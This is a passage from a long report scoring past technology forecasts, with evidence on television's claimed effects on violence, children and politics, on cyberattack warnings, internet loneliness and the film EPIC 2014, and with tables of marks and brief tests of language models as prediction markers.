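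Splitting a sentence into more claims can inflate the total even if no verdict changes. The toll-gate sentence could become five claims: a camera reads the plate, a computer checks it for wanted persons, for stolen cars and for unpaid tickets, and police wait down the road. If each earned a 2 for 2026, Westin's total would rise from 6 of 10 to 14 of 18, or from 60 to 78 percent, though he would have foreseen nothing more. The second step should therefore split a sentence only where each part makes a new prediction and could prove wrong while the others hold.

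Forecasters who mark their own work have a strong incentive to make all these mistakes. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his past predictions and counted 86 percent as correct. Independent markers later examined the predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009, and Karnofsky reports that they found about as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. They judged his predictions for 2019 more harshly, marking 52 percent as flatly false.

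Westin's wording would also have let him mark his own forecast generously. He predicted a record of every "significant" movement and transaction, so he could have decided that anything missing from the record was not significant. His 1972 study of how American organizations used databanks gave him better evidence than most forecasters collect, but an outsider should still mark the forecast.

### Language models as markers

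Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for every author worth checking would take a lot of work. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could do some of that work. He gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, a newspaper article by Asimov from which Arb had taken 14 predictions. In a representative run, the model listed 15 entries and missed four of Arb's predictions. It gave seven of the ten matched predictions the same correctness mark as Arb had.

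That agreement is somewhat inflated, since Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the marks closer to Arb's. The number of predictions the models extracted also varied. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 in the same article, even with its randomness setting at zero, and o1 found 12 to 17. Part of the problem was that the models sometimes merged statements that Arb had counted separately. Spicer did not ask the models to judge difficulty.

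In another early-2025 test, OpenAI's o3-mini read the scenario of 2022 to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo had written in 2021. A human reader had listed 33 predictions. The model listed 29, of which the reader accepted 23, including two that the reader had missed. The model was much worse at marking whether predictions were correct. On the scale from 0 to 2, its marks differed from the human's by 0.75 on average. Giving every prediction a 2 would have been off by only about 0.5, because most of the predictions for the years it covered had come true by the human's marks. The model also gave a verdict on a prediction about 2030.

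Neither the model nor the human was a strong judge in that comparison. The model had no web search and its training data stopped in October 2023, while the human spent about an hour on the marks and relied mostly on intuition. Both tests also used models that are now nearly two years old and far weaker than current ones. The tests are therefore poor evidence of how well a model with search would judge the same claims today.

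A more recent system uses AI agents with web search to write forecasting questions. The agents turned 2,500 starting texts and topics into 14,073 complete questions with criteria for settling them. Other agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity, difficulty and whether it could be settled, and passed 1,793, about one in eight. Removing duplicates left 1,499. This work corresponds to the second and third steps, and a marker could use similar checks to find loose criteria in an old story before looking at how it turned out.

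## Television: violence, passive children and the decay of public life

Television spread through the United States in little more than a decade. By 1960, 87 percent of households had a set and were watching five and a half hours a day, according to *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006). Signals reached some towns years before others, often for reasons that had little to do with the residents, such as a mountain in the way or a government freeze on new licenses. Researchers have used these delays as natural experiments, comparing towns that got television early with those that got it late to estimate what would have happened without it.

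Old warnings are hard to judge without such comparisons, because a trend alone can mislead. Violent crime may fall even while television keeps it slightly higher than it would otherwise be. A forecast can therefore fail because the outcome moved in the opposite direction, or because television had the predicted effect but it was much smaller than the author expected.

### Ten thousand homicides a year

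The most precise warning came from Brandon Centerwall, a psychiatrist at the University of Washington. In *Television and Violence*, Centerwall (1992) wrote in the American Medical Association's journal that exposure before adolescence does damage that lasts into adulthood. He wrote in The Public Interest (1993) that if nobody had invented television, the United States would have "10,000 fewer homicides each year", 70,000 fewer rapes and 700,000 fewer injurious assaults. He added that even a gentle child might be "murdered or maimed by someone else's child".

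Centerwall's evidence came mainly from South Africa, where the government did not allow television until 1975. Its Afrikaner leaders feared that imported British and American shows would favor the country's English speakers. From 1945 to 1974, the homicide rate rose 93 percent among white Americans and 92 percent in Canada, but fell 7 percent among white South Africans. Centerwall considered and rejected several other explanations, including economic growth, civil unrest, alcohol and guns. In North America the doubling came 10 to 15 years after television arrived, about the time it took the first young viewers to grow up. If television caused the whole doubling, half of all homicides would not have happened without it, or about 10,000 of the roughly 20,000 a year in the United States in the late 1980s.

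Most studies of individual children found that viewing made them only slightly more aggressive, which seems too little to double the murder rate. Centerwall replied that small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. In the mid-1950s about one American in 20,000 committed murder each year. If aggressiveness follows a bell curve, those people lie at least 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If television moves 8 percent of the population from below the old average to above it, the whole curve shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. About one person in 9,000 then passes the same threshold, which slightly more than doubles the murder rate. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the bell curve holds almost four standard deviations out and that television shifts potential murderers as much as everyone else. Centerwall gave no evidence for either assumption.

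He also predicted in 1989 that the white South African homicide rate would double between 1985 and 1990, according to *Believe it* in AFA Journal, which is published by a conservative Christian campaign group. The rate was 2.5 per 100,000 in the last year before television and reached 5.8 in 1987. The forecast was correct, although the rate had already risen 56 percent by 1983, so he was extending a trend. Its success is weaker evidence that television caused the rise. In Deseret News' *Television Violence Linked to Doubling of Homicide Rates in U.S*, the sociologist Ronald Kessler objected that many other things arrive in a society along with television. In South Africa they included an uprising against apartheid and, from 1985, a state of emergency.

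Jensen (2001) tested the alternative explanations together in *Invention of Television as a Cause of Homicide*. In the American data, the link between television and homicide disappeared once he included family breakdown and alcohol use, and the results for Canada and South Africa were similar. He did not claim to rule out every effect of the media.

The book chapter *Television Violence* describes American violence peaking in the early 1990s "before plummeting once again". The FBI counted about 24,700 murders in 1991 and 15,600 in 2000, and by 2024 the violent crime rate was less than half its 1991 level. If anything, Centerwall had expected violence to rise. In 1993 he wrote that second- and third-generation effects of television were accumulating, because heavy viewers had grown up to punish their own children more harshly.

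The fall does not by itself refute his estimate, since policing, prisons or the economy could have outweighed television. But the estimate implies an implausibly low murder rate without television. The country had about 14,200 murders in 2014. Subtracting 10,000 leaves a rate of 1.3 per 100,000, about a quarter of the rate he gave for the mid-1950s, when the first television generation were still children. Even if he meant half of all murders rather than a fixed number, the rate would be 2.2, less than half the 1950s level. His remedy cannot explain the fall either. He asked Congress to require channel locks in new sets, and a 1996 law required a blocking chip, but manufacturers did not have to fit it until 2000.

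The smaller claim, that television makes children more aggressive, has better support. Poor reception kept television out of a Canadian town that researchers called Notel until 1973. *The Impact of Television* (1986), by Tannis Williams of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues, compared Notel with two similar towns that already had television. Observers who did not know the study's purpose recorded physical aggression among 45 first- and second-graders across the three towns, then observed the same children two years later. By Centerwall's account, aggression had risen 160 percent in Notel and had not changed in the other towns.

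The rise is large, but it comes from perhaps fifteen children in one town, where any other local change in those two years would look like an effect of television. Charlton, Panting and colleagues (2000), in *Children's Playground Behaviour Across Five Years of Broadcast Television*, also note that some Notel households had been picking up weak signals and that residents watched in other people's homes. This earlier viewing would tend to hide an effect of television, so it does not explain the rise.

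Charlton and colleagues found no such rise on St Helena, a British island of about 5,600 people in the South Atlantic that first received broadcast television in 1995. They filmed children aged 3 to 8 in two school playgrounds in 1994 and 2000. Coders counted kind and hostile acts, and the researchers made 64 comparisons between the two years. Nine showed a statistically significant change, while chance alone would produce about three. Among those nine, hostile behavior fell in two and rose in none. Kind acts fell in five and rose in two, so the result is not entirely reassuring.

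The island is also an imperfect test. Many families already had video recorders, although most children aged 3 and 4 watched only about 11 minutes a day. Charlton and colleagues filmed groups rather than following individual children, so they could not link a child's behavior to what that child watched. The children of 2000 were also far too young for the island to test a theory about adult homicide.

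The two experiments together fit the cautious conclusion of the US Surgeon General's inquiry of 1969–72. *A History of Panic Over Entertainment Technology* (Ferguson and Faye, 2018) recounts that the inquiry's 23 studies suggested television might make some children more aggressive, and that parents, personality and neighborhood also mattered. Centerwall's claim about aggression was therefore familiar by 1992, and the number he added to it was wrong.

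### Children's minds

Two popular books of the late 1970s took the argument beyond violence. In *The Plug-In Drug* (1977), the journalist Marie Winn compared viewing to an addiction. She described a small child sitting slack and silent in front of the set, missing the play, talk and reading through which children develop. In *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978), Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, argued that nobody could reform the medium. He thought the glowing image itself made viewers passive, and that its effects amounted to "conditioning for autocratic control".

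Both authors held that watching television did harm, whatever was on. This is the most interesting claim in either book, since most experts of the day worried about violent programs, and natural experiments can test it.

Winn was right that television took time from other things, but researchers had already measured that. In 1959 a study compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched 100 minutes a day. They spent 33 fewer minutes playing, 13 fewer sleeping and 20 fewer reading and going to the movies than first-graders in the other town.

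The effect on ability is less clear. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) uses the American license freeze of 1948–52, which delayed television in many cities, to study the 1965 test scores of more than 300,000 students in grades 6, 9 and 12. Within one city, an older student might have had no television before starting school while a younger one had always had it. By comparing such students, the paper estimates that each extra preschool year with television raised later scores by 0.02 standard deviations. The data rule out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or 0.15 over five preschool years if the yearly effects add up. Children of less educated mothers and children from homes where English was not the main language gained most.

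In a later edition of her book, Winn was among those who blamed television for the fall in verbal SAT scores in the 1970s. Gentzkow and Shapiro's result makes preschool viewing an unlikely cause, though they warn that it does not cover school-age viewing or television after the 1950s. American nine-year-olds also read better in 2012 than in 1971, after four more decades of heavy viewing, according to the federal government's long-running assessment.

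Norway provides the best evidence of harm. The state broadcaster had a monopoly until December 1981, after which cable brought commercial channels to different municipalities in different years. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) compared young people across places and birth years. According to Markussen's column *Idiotboksen* ("The Idiot Box") in the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, each year of access to cable in childhood lowered boys' scores on the army's ability test by 0.08 IQ points and their high school completion rate by 0.3 percentage points. Girls did not take the test in those years, and their graduation rates did not change.

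Over eighteen years of access to cable television, the estimated loss comes to about 1.4 IQ points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Norwegian conscripts' scores had been falling since the early 1990s, and Markussen thinks cable explains part of the decline but far from all. Cable added 10 to 20 minutes of viewing a day, all of it light entertainment, and boys read less. The loss in IQ was largest among boys from educated families.

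The American and Norwegian results, though seemingly contradictory, both fit the explanation that television's effect depends on what it replaces. It helped children who would otherwise have heard little English and harmed boys who would otherwise have read books. The effect also depends on the program. *Does television impair intellect?* (2007), a research round-up, describes well-documented benefits from *Sesame Street* and similar shows, but also cites a study finding that television's arrival in Canada lowered second-graders' reading scores. Winn was thus partly right that television could weaken children's minds, but she and Mander were wrong that the choice of program made no difference.

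### Public life

Early hopes for television's effect on politics were high. Gentzkow quotes the CBS president Frank Stanton, who in 1962 foresaw a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". Neil Postman of New York University predicted the opposite in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985). He argued that television turned news, religion, schooling and elections into entertainment, and that a nation was at risk when "a people become an audience and their public business a vaudeville act". He wrote that Americans were "quite likely the least well-informed people in the Western world".

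In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam estimated that electronic entertainment, above all television, accounted for perhaps a quarter of the decline since the 1960s in Americans' civic life, including voting, club membership and visits to friends. He attributed about half to the passing of an unusually civic generation, and noted that the two causes overlapped, since the less civic generations had grown up with television.

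Gentzkow tested the claim about voting by comparing some 3,000 counties according to when they first received a television signal. Television lowered turnout in midterm elections by about 2 percent per decade after it arrived, enough to explain half of the midterm decline since the 1950s. In presidential years, the estimated effect was about a quarter of the decline, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People had switched from newspapers and radio, which covered local races, to a medium that mostly did not. In 1952, voters in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress.

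Putnam's estimate of a quarter is therefore plausible for voting. But if people raised on television were permanently less likely to vote, turnout should have kept falling as they replaced older generations. Instead, turnout in 2018 was the highest for a midterm in about a century, and turnout in 2020 was the highest for a presidential election since 1900. As with homicide, television may have had an effect, but other factors later reversed the trend.

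Canada provides a sharper test of what caused the fall in turnout. In the 1950s its government allowed only one station per market, so a district had either a public station, which carried national news, or a private one, which carried more than twice as much local information. Both carried similar amounts of entertainment. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) found that turnout fell only in the districts with public television, which would be hard to explain if television itself made voters passive.

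The Italian evidence comes closest to Postman's subject. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial network, Mediaset, which carried almost nothing but light entertainment and movies and had no newscasts until 1991. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2018), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei compared towns that could receive it by 1985 with similar towns where hills weakened the signal. Almost everyone could watch by 1990, so the comparison measures the effect of only a few extra years of exposure.

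When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, a television signal stronger by one standard deviation added about 0.85 percentage points to his party's vote. The effect lasted through five elections but faded in 2013, when towns with a stronger signal gave extra support to a different populist party, the Five Star Movement.

Italians who were under 10 in 1985 and lived where the signal was strong scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy when tested as adults. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association. These figures are imprecise because the surveys had few people in each age group. Army records of 1.36 million conscripts show a much smaller average effect, 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, though the share with very low scores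 rose from about 2.4 to 2.6 percent. Turnout did not fall in any of the six elections Durante and colleagues studied.

### Was Postman right?

There is a strong case that Postman got the direction of change right. Nine years after his book, Italy elected Silvio Berlusconi, a television magnate who spoke in slogans and had founded his party three months before the vote. The United States later elected the host of a reality show. Durante and colleagues found that Berlusconi's language was easier to follow than that of his rivals, and that early viewers of his Mediaset channels were more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote. Young Norwegians' reading time fell from 39 to 10 minutes a day between 1980 and 2000, as their viewing rose.

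The usual objection is that Neil Postman's claims in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* are too vague to test. He gave no dates, and no event could disprove his gravest warning, that "culture-death is a clear possibility". His claim that politics had become show business was also hardly a forecast in 1985, when a former film actor was already president. Nor was such politics new, since William Henry Harrison's supporters had campaigned for him in 1840 with songs, parades and hard cider.

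Postman's central claim gets no mark below, but he did commit himself on one point. "The best things on television are its junk," he wrote, because nobody was seriously threatened by it. He thought the danger lay in programs that claimed to be serious, and he named *60 Minutes* and *Sesame Street* as worse for the public than the comedy *Cheers*. The evidence points the other way. *Sesame Street* helped children, and in both Italy and Norway light entertainment did the harm. The Italian study is the best support for Postman's conclusion, but it is also the best evidence against his reasoning, because the harm came from Mediaset's light entertainment.

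### The marks

Only Centerwall's South African forecast had a date. For the other claims, the first mark applies fifteen years after publication, the longest lag Centerwall gave before television's effects would show in adults. The second mark is for 2026. The two marks are the same for every claim because most of the claims describe effects their writers believed television was already having.

| Claim | Component | Difficulty | Marks (own date / 2026) | Reason |
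|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centerwall: childhood viewing makes people more aggressive | Mechanism | 2 | 1 / 1 | Large rise in Notel, none on St Helena, small effects in most other studies |
| Centerwall: white South African homicide doubles by 1985–90 | Size | 3 | 2 / 2 | From 2.5 to 5.8 per 100,000 by 1987, whatever the cause |
| Centerwall: without television, 10,000 fewer US homicides a year | Size | 4 | 0 / 0 | The link vanished in Jensen's analysis, and the number became implausible as homicide fell |
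| Winn: television takes time from play, sleep and reading | Use | 1 | 2 / 2 | True, and already measured in 1959 |
| Winn and Mander: viewing weakens children's minds | Mechanism | 3 | 1 / 1 | Small harm in Norway and Italy, none from American preschool viewing in the 1950s |
| Winn and Mander: the harm comes whatever is on | Mechanism | 4 | 0 / 0 | Educational programs help |
| Postman: serious programs do more harm than entertainment | Mechanism | 4 | 0 / 0 | The measured harm came from entertainment |
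| Postman: television leaves the public less informed about politics | Mechanism | 3 | 1 / 1 | True of congressional candidates in 1952, but less clear since |
| Putnam: television explains about a quarter of civic decline | Size | 3 | 1 / 1 | Plausible for voting, untested for most other activities |
| **Total** | | | **8 of 18 / 8 of 18** | |

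## The internet: cyber catastrophe, loneliness and the end of the news

Television's critics mostly predicted damage that would take a generation to appear, while the best-known warnings about the internet predicted a single day when hackers would shut down a country. Those warnings are hard to disprove, even though one enormous event sounds easier to check than a slow decline, because an attack that hasn't happened yet still could. People also warned at the time that the internet would make its users lonely and put newspapers out of business, and those forecasts are easier to check.

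### An electronic Pearl Harbor

The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and officials and contractors soon took up the phrase. In 1995 Ronald Gove of the defense contractor SAIC said that an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to Elon University. The CIA's director, John Deutch, used Schwartau's phrase in 1996.

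Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for security and counterterrorism, gave a speech on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor (US Information Service, *Excerpts*, 1998). He said that an electronic attack would be "much, much worse" than Pearl Harbor because it would strike civilian industry nationwide rather than a single fleet. That February, intruders had gained control of more than 20 military logistics computers while the United States was preparing to send forces to the Persian Gulf. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two 14-year-olds in California. Clarke asked his audience to imagine what a determined enemy could do.

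The critic George Smith thought the same break-in showed how little hackers could do. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998), he compared it with a 1994 intrusion at an Air Force laboratory, where two young Britons had wandered through systems they did not understand. Smith argued that an attacker would need inside knowledge to falsify a military database convincingly, and that anyone with an inside agent could have the agent smash the server instead. He also traced the source of a popular statistic in the debate, that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The responsible agency had received about 500 reports and multiplied by 500, assuming that only one intrusion in 500 was reported. Smith added that people who warned of the threat often sold protection against it. For example, an executive at SAIC, Gove's employer, was a main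 author of a 1997 report that urged the government to spend $580 million on security research.

Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave the most famous version of this warning in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), a speech to business executives. He said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities and shut down power across large parts of the country. Together, such attacks could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". His one real example of large-scale destruction was a virus that had wrecked more than 30,000 office computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier, without hurting anyone.

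Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019) traced the phrase from 1991 to 2016 and found that its meaning had hardly changed. It also found that officials did most to spread the phrase, while reporters passed on their claims unchecked. In 2016, Russian hackers interfered in the US presidential election without damaging any infrastructure. Many people concluded that warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor had drawn the country's attention away from this kind of attack.

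### Fifteen minutes in *Cyber War*

Clarke and Robert Knake, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the story at length in their 2010 bestseller *Cyber War*. They wrote it in the second person. In a passage that Michael Wolraich quotes, the Treasury secretary tells "you" that the Federal Reserve has lost its data and its backups.

*The Attack Coming From Bytes, Not Bombs* (Kakutani, 2010) summarizes Clarke and Knake's scenario of a cyberattack on the United States. The Pentagon's networks collapse, refineries burn, chemical plants release chlorine, gas pipelines explode, passenger jets collide, trains derail and satellites spin out of their orbits. Blackouts reach New York, Los Angeles, Washington and more than 100 other American cities. Several thousand people die, food runs short and looting begins. Clarke and Knake wrote that one of several nation-states "could do that today,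 in fifteen minutes".

If an attacker had an 80 percent chance of causing each of ten such events, and the events were independent, the chance of all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A state able to wreck refineries could probably wreck pipelines too, so the events are not independent, but all ten happening is still much less likely than a bad blackout.

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, checked the evidence in Clarke and Knake's book. Clarke and Knake partly blamed a computer worm for the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, but a joint US-Canadian inquiry had found that no malicious software contributed. They blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which three investigations attributed to soot and dust on the insulators. Most of their remaining public evidence came from attacks that flood websites with requests, a method they called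 primitive. They explained the lack of anything worse by suggesting that the Russians were "probably saving their best cyber weapons", which meant that the absence of a serious attack could never count as evidence against them.

Both sides had interests at stake. Clarke ran a security consultancy, while Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally opposes the kind of regulation he wanted. Clarke also had credibility because he had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001. Terry Gross, the host of Fresh Air, told him in *Richard Clarke On The Growing 'Cyberwar' Threat* (2010) that she took his warnings very seriously for that reason.

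### What hackers have done since

About two months after *Cyber War* appeared, a security firm in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It had been making Iran's uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Stuxnet was better evidence than anything in the book that code can destroy machinery.

| Attack | What it did |
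|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2016 | Cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power for about an hour |
| NotPetya, worldwide, 2017 | Wiped computers far beyond its Ukrainian targets; the White House put the damage at $10 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Stopped a main fuel supply to the East Coast for five days |
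| Change Healthcare, United States, 2024 | Disrupted medical payments for weeks and exposed the data of about 190 million people |
| Jaguar Land Rover, Britain, 2025 | Halted car production for about five weeks, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Hit some 30 wind and solar farms and a large heating plant, but nobody lost power or heat |

The Ukrainian attacks came closest to the blackout Clarke and Knake described. The hackers in the 2015 attack spent months inside the utilities' networks before cutting the power, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand.

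In the costliest attacks, criminals or spies instead froze the computers that companies use for billing, shipping and payments, and business stopped. The criminals who hit Colonial reached only its office network, and the company itself closed the pipeline as a precaution. Panicked drivers then emptied thousands of filling stations. In 2025, attacks on retailers left gaps on British supermarket shelves. These shortages were milder than those in the book and did not lead to looting.

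A few of the book's other events have happened on a small scale. A 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź had already derailed four trams in 2008 with a converted television remote control, injuring twelve people. Hackers started a fire at an Iranian steelworks in 2022. No cyberattack is known to have caused chlorine clouds, midair collisions or the loss of satellites, paralyzed the Pentagon, erased a central bank's records or killed thousands of people. A London hospital trust said in 2025 that a ransomware attack had contributed to one patient's death by delaying a blood test.

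The sceptics got one thing wrong. Clarke and Knake wrote that foreign states had planted logic bombs, hidden programs that an attacker can set off later, in the American grid, and Brito and Watkins called this speculation. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept hidden access to some infrastructure networks, including energy and water systems, for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt those systems in a crisis. The agencies described access rather than planted bombs, but their findings are much closer to the book's claim than to its critics' view.

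### Why the catastrophe has not come

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could bring down infrastructure, and looked at how people had responded to earlier disasters to see whether society would fall apart. Air-power theorists of the 1920s had expected bombing to paralyze industrial nations, but Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the Second World War. Within a day of the atomic bomb, survivors in Hiroshima had restored power to some areas and bank staff had begun making payments. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people for two days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but New Yorkers directed traffic themselves and crime did not jump.

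Lawson's cases are strong evidence against forecasts of panic and looting, but weaker evidence against forecasts of deaths, because the blackout in *Cyber War* lasts much longer than two days. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 winter storm, when millions of homes lost power in freezing weather, and most of those deaths involved no breakdown of public order.

In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2013) asked why anyone would launch a catastrophic cyberattack. He accused the pessimists of treating what an enemy could do as what it would do. He argued that states use force to make others give way or to take something from them, and that hacking serves both purposes badly. A threat works only if the victim believes it, but an attacker who proves that he can get into a power grid also shows its owner what to repair. An anonymous attacker cannot win concessions,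 because the victim does not know whom to give them to. The damage is also usually temporary, so it helps the attacker only if soldiers arrive before it is repaired.

Gartzke concluded that hacking would mostly help states that were already strong, as a supplement to ordinary force. Russia used it that way on the morning it invaded Ukraine in 2022, when its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. Panetta had also described the worst case as a cyberattack combined with a physical one.

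The argument is weakest for attackers who want destruction for its own sake. Clarke told Gross that China had too much invested in the world economy to wreck it, but that North Korea did not and might "pull the temple down around it".

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, argued in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that most groups and most states lacked the skill to cause physical damage, and that the few that could feared retaliation. He also reported that someone asked the person who wrote one of the first reports on the subject, in the 1990s, why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when it clearly was not going to happen. The man answered that he had hoped to scare people into action. Lewis did not name him, and one anecdote proves nothing about Clarke or Panetta, but it shows why readers cannot safely infer how likely a forecaster thinks a disaster is from how urgently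 he describes it.

Lewis also relied on the record, which then held 25 years without a catastrophe. Clarke's reply to this kind of argument was that nuclear weapons had never crippled the country either. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, as he acknowledged in the same interview. But he was right that a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a catastrophic attack had been 2 percent in every year since 1991, 35 years would pass without one about half the time (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). The record is much stronger evidence against the view that a catastrophic attack was close. If the odds had been even in each five-year period, the chance of seven periods without one would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1 percent. In early 2013, according to the Cato Institute, the head of Homeland Security said that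 a "cyber 9/11" could happen "imminently". Perhaps the warnings themselves prompted enough defensive work to prevent it, as people also argue about the millennium bug.

The past may also be a poor guide to the next few years, because Lewis's point about skill is out of date. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems had broken into a hardened test network without human help, although nobody was defending it.

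Gartzke's argument about motive still holds, because a state with nothing to gain from a blackout has no reason to cause one even if it becomes easier. But if AI supplies the skill, people with no country to protect from retaliation could also attempt one, and they are the hardest to deter.

### Lonely users

In the mid-1990s Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families computers and internet connections, and followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported that heavier users talked less with their families, kept up with fewer people, and became slightly lonelier and more depressed, even though people used the internet mainly to communicate.

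The New York Times ran the story under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", but the effects it reported were small. Each additional hour online per week was associated with a rise of 1 percent on the depression scale and 0.4 percent on the loneliness scale, and with the loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. That last figure cannot hold for heavy users, because it implies that someone online 25 hours a week would have no acquaintances left. The study also had no comparison group, so it could not separate the internet's effects from ordinary changes in a family's life.

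Kraut and his colleagues followed up 208 of the participants after about three years and reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that most of the harm had faded. It may have faded because the families learned to use the internet better, or because the internet improved for them as their friends and relatives came online. The researchers also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In that group, internet use generally went with more social contact and greater well-being, although introverts and people with little social support did worse.

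Later research has offered little support for the original warning. A 2010 analysis by Chiungjung Huang pooled 40 studies and found a correlation of about −0.04 between internet use and well-being, which is close to zero. The warning earns partial credit because it holds for some users.

### The newspaper that went offline

*EPIC 2014*, an eight-minute film that the young journalists Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson released in November 2004, is a mock documentary from a fictional Museum of Media History. The narrator looks back from 2014 on how the press ceased to exist. In 2007 Microsoft launches a network that ranks news by what each user's friends are reading. Google and Amazon merge in 2008 to form Googlezon. Its computers learn to pull facts and sentences out of everyone's reporting and write a different story for each reader. The New York Times sues, and loses in the Supreme Court in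 2011. In 2014 Googlezon launches EPIC, which assembles a personal news package from material that anyone can contribute, and pays contributors a small share of the advertising money. The Times goes offline in protest and becomes a print newsletter for the elite and the elderly.

Sloan and Thompson gave no probabilities, and their film is closer to a scenario than a forecast. But it makes definite statements with dates, and journalists shared it as a warning about their own future. Its marks have a separate subtotal below so that readers who consider it satire can exclude them.

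The film was often right about services, though mostly wrong about the companies behind them. Google and Amazon never merged, but Facebook was ranking items from users' friends by 2006, and by 2013 about 30 percent of American adults got news there. YouTube began sharing advertising revenue with ordinary contributors in 2007. Computers that write a separate account for each reader took much longer to arrive. In 2014 the Associated Press was automating company earnings reports, but every reader got the same version. Chatbots now write individual news summaries on request, using other people's reporting. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in December 2023, twelve years later than the lawsuit in the film.

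The film was wrong about the Times, which ended 2014 with about 900,000 digital subscriptions and had more than 12 million subscribers by late 2025. It was closer on the rest of the industry. American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. But those jobs disappeared before machines could write the news, largely because advertisers had moved to Google, Facebook and other websites. Anyone who had relied on the film to save newspapers would have prepared for a copyright fight while newspapers lost their advertising. Sloan and Thompson also expected personal news to be narrow and often untrue, a fear similar to those people later raised about social media feeds.

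### The marks

The table treats each event in Clarke and Knake's story as something they told readers to expect, because their subtitle called cyber war "the next threat to national security". A stricter marker might leave every event unsettled until somebody tried it, since they wrote about what an attack "could" do. An event scores 1 if even a small real case has happened anywhere in the world. Their claim that a state could already carry out all of the events at once remains unsettled.

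The first mark for *Cyber War*, which described an attack possible "today", is for 2010, and the first mark for the film is for 2014. Kraut and colleagues gave no date, so the first mark for their claim is for fifteen years after publication, as it was for television.

| Claim | Component | Difficulty | Marks (own date / 2026) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber War*: blackouts hit more than 100 American cities | Size | 3 | 0 / 1 | Hackers have cut power only in Ukraine, and only for hours |
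| *Cyber War*: attackers wreck refineries, pipelines and generators | Capability | 3 | 1 / 1 | Stuxnet broke centrifuges; a steelworks burned in 2022 |
| *Cyber War*: trains derail | Capability | 2 | 1 / 1 | Four trams in Łódź, two years before the book |
| *Cyber War*, five claims: chlorine clouds, midair collisions, lost satellites, Pentagon networks down, Federal Reserve data gone | Capability | 4 each | 0 of 10 / 0 of 10 | No known case |
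| *Cyber War*: food runs short and people loot | Mechanism | 3 | 0 / 1 | Some empty shelves and dry filling stations, no looting |
| *Cyber War*: several thousand people die | Size | 4 | 0 / 0 | One death with an attack as a confirmed contributing cause |
| *Cyber War*: foreign states have planted logic bombs in the US grid | Use | 2 | Unsettled / 1 | Agencies confirmed hidden Chinese access, not bombs |
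| *Cyber War*: one state could do all this in fifteen minutes | Capability | 4 | Unsettled / Unsettled | Nobody has tried |
| ***Cyber War* subtotal** | | | **2 of 20 / 5 of 22** | |
| Kraut and colleagues: internet use makes people lonelier and more depressed | Mechanism | 3 | 1 / 1 | Faded in their own follow-up, but holds for some users |
| *EPIC 2014*: Google and Amazon merge | Mechanism | 4 | 0 / 0 | They remain rivals |
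| *EPIC 2014*: a network ranks news by what friends read | Use | 3 | 2 / 2 | Facebook, though the film credited Microsoft |
| *EPIC 2014*: ordinary contributors earn a share of advertising | Use | 4 | 2 / 2 | YouTube, from 2007 |
| *EPIC 2014*: computers write a different news story for each reader | Capability | 4 | 0 / 2 | Chatbots do this now |
| *EPIC 2014*: the Times sues over copying and loses in the Supreme Court | Mechanism | 4 | 0 / 1 | It sued in 2023; the Supreme Court has not ruled |
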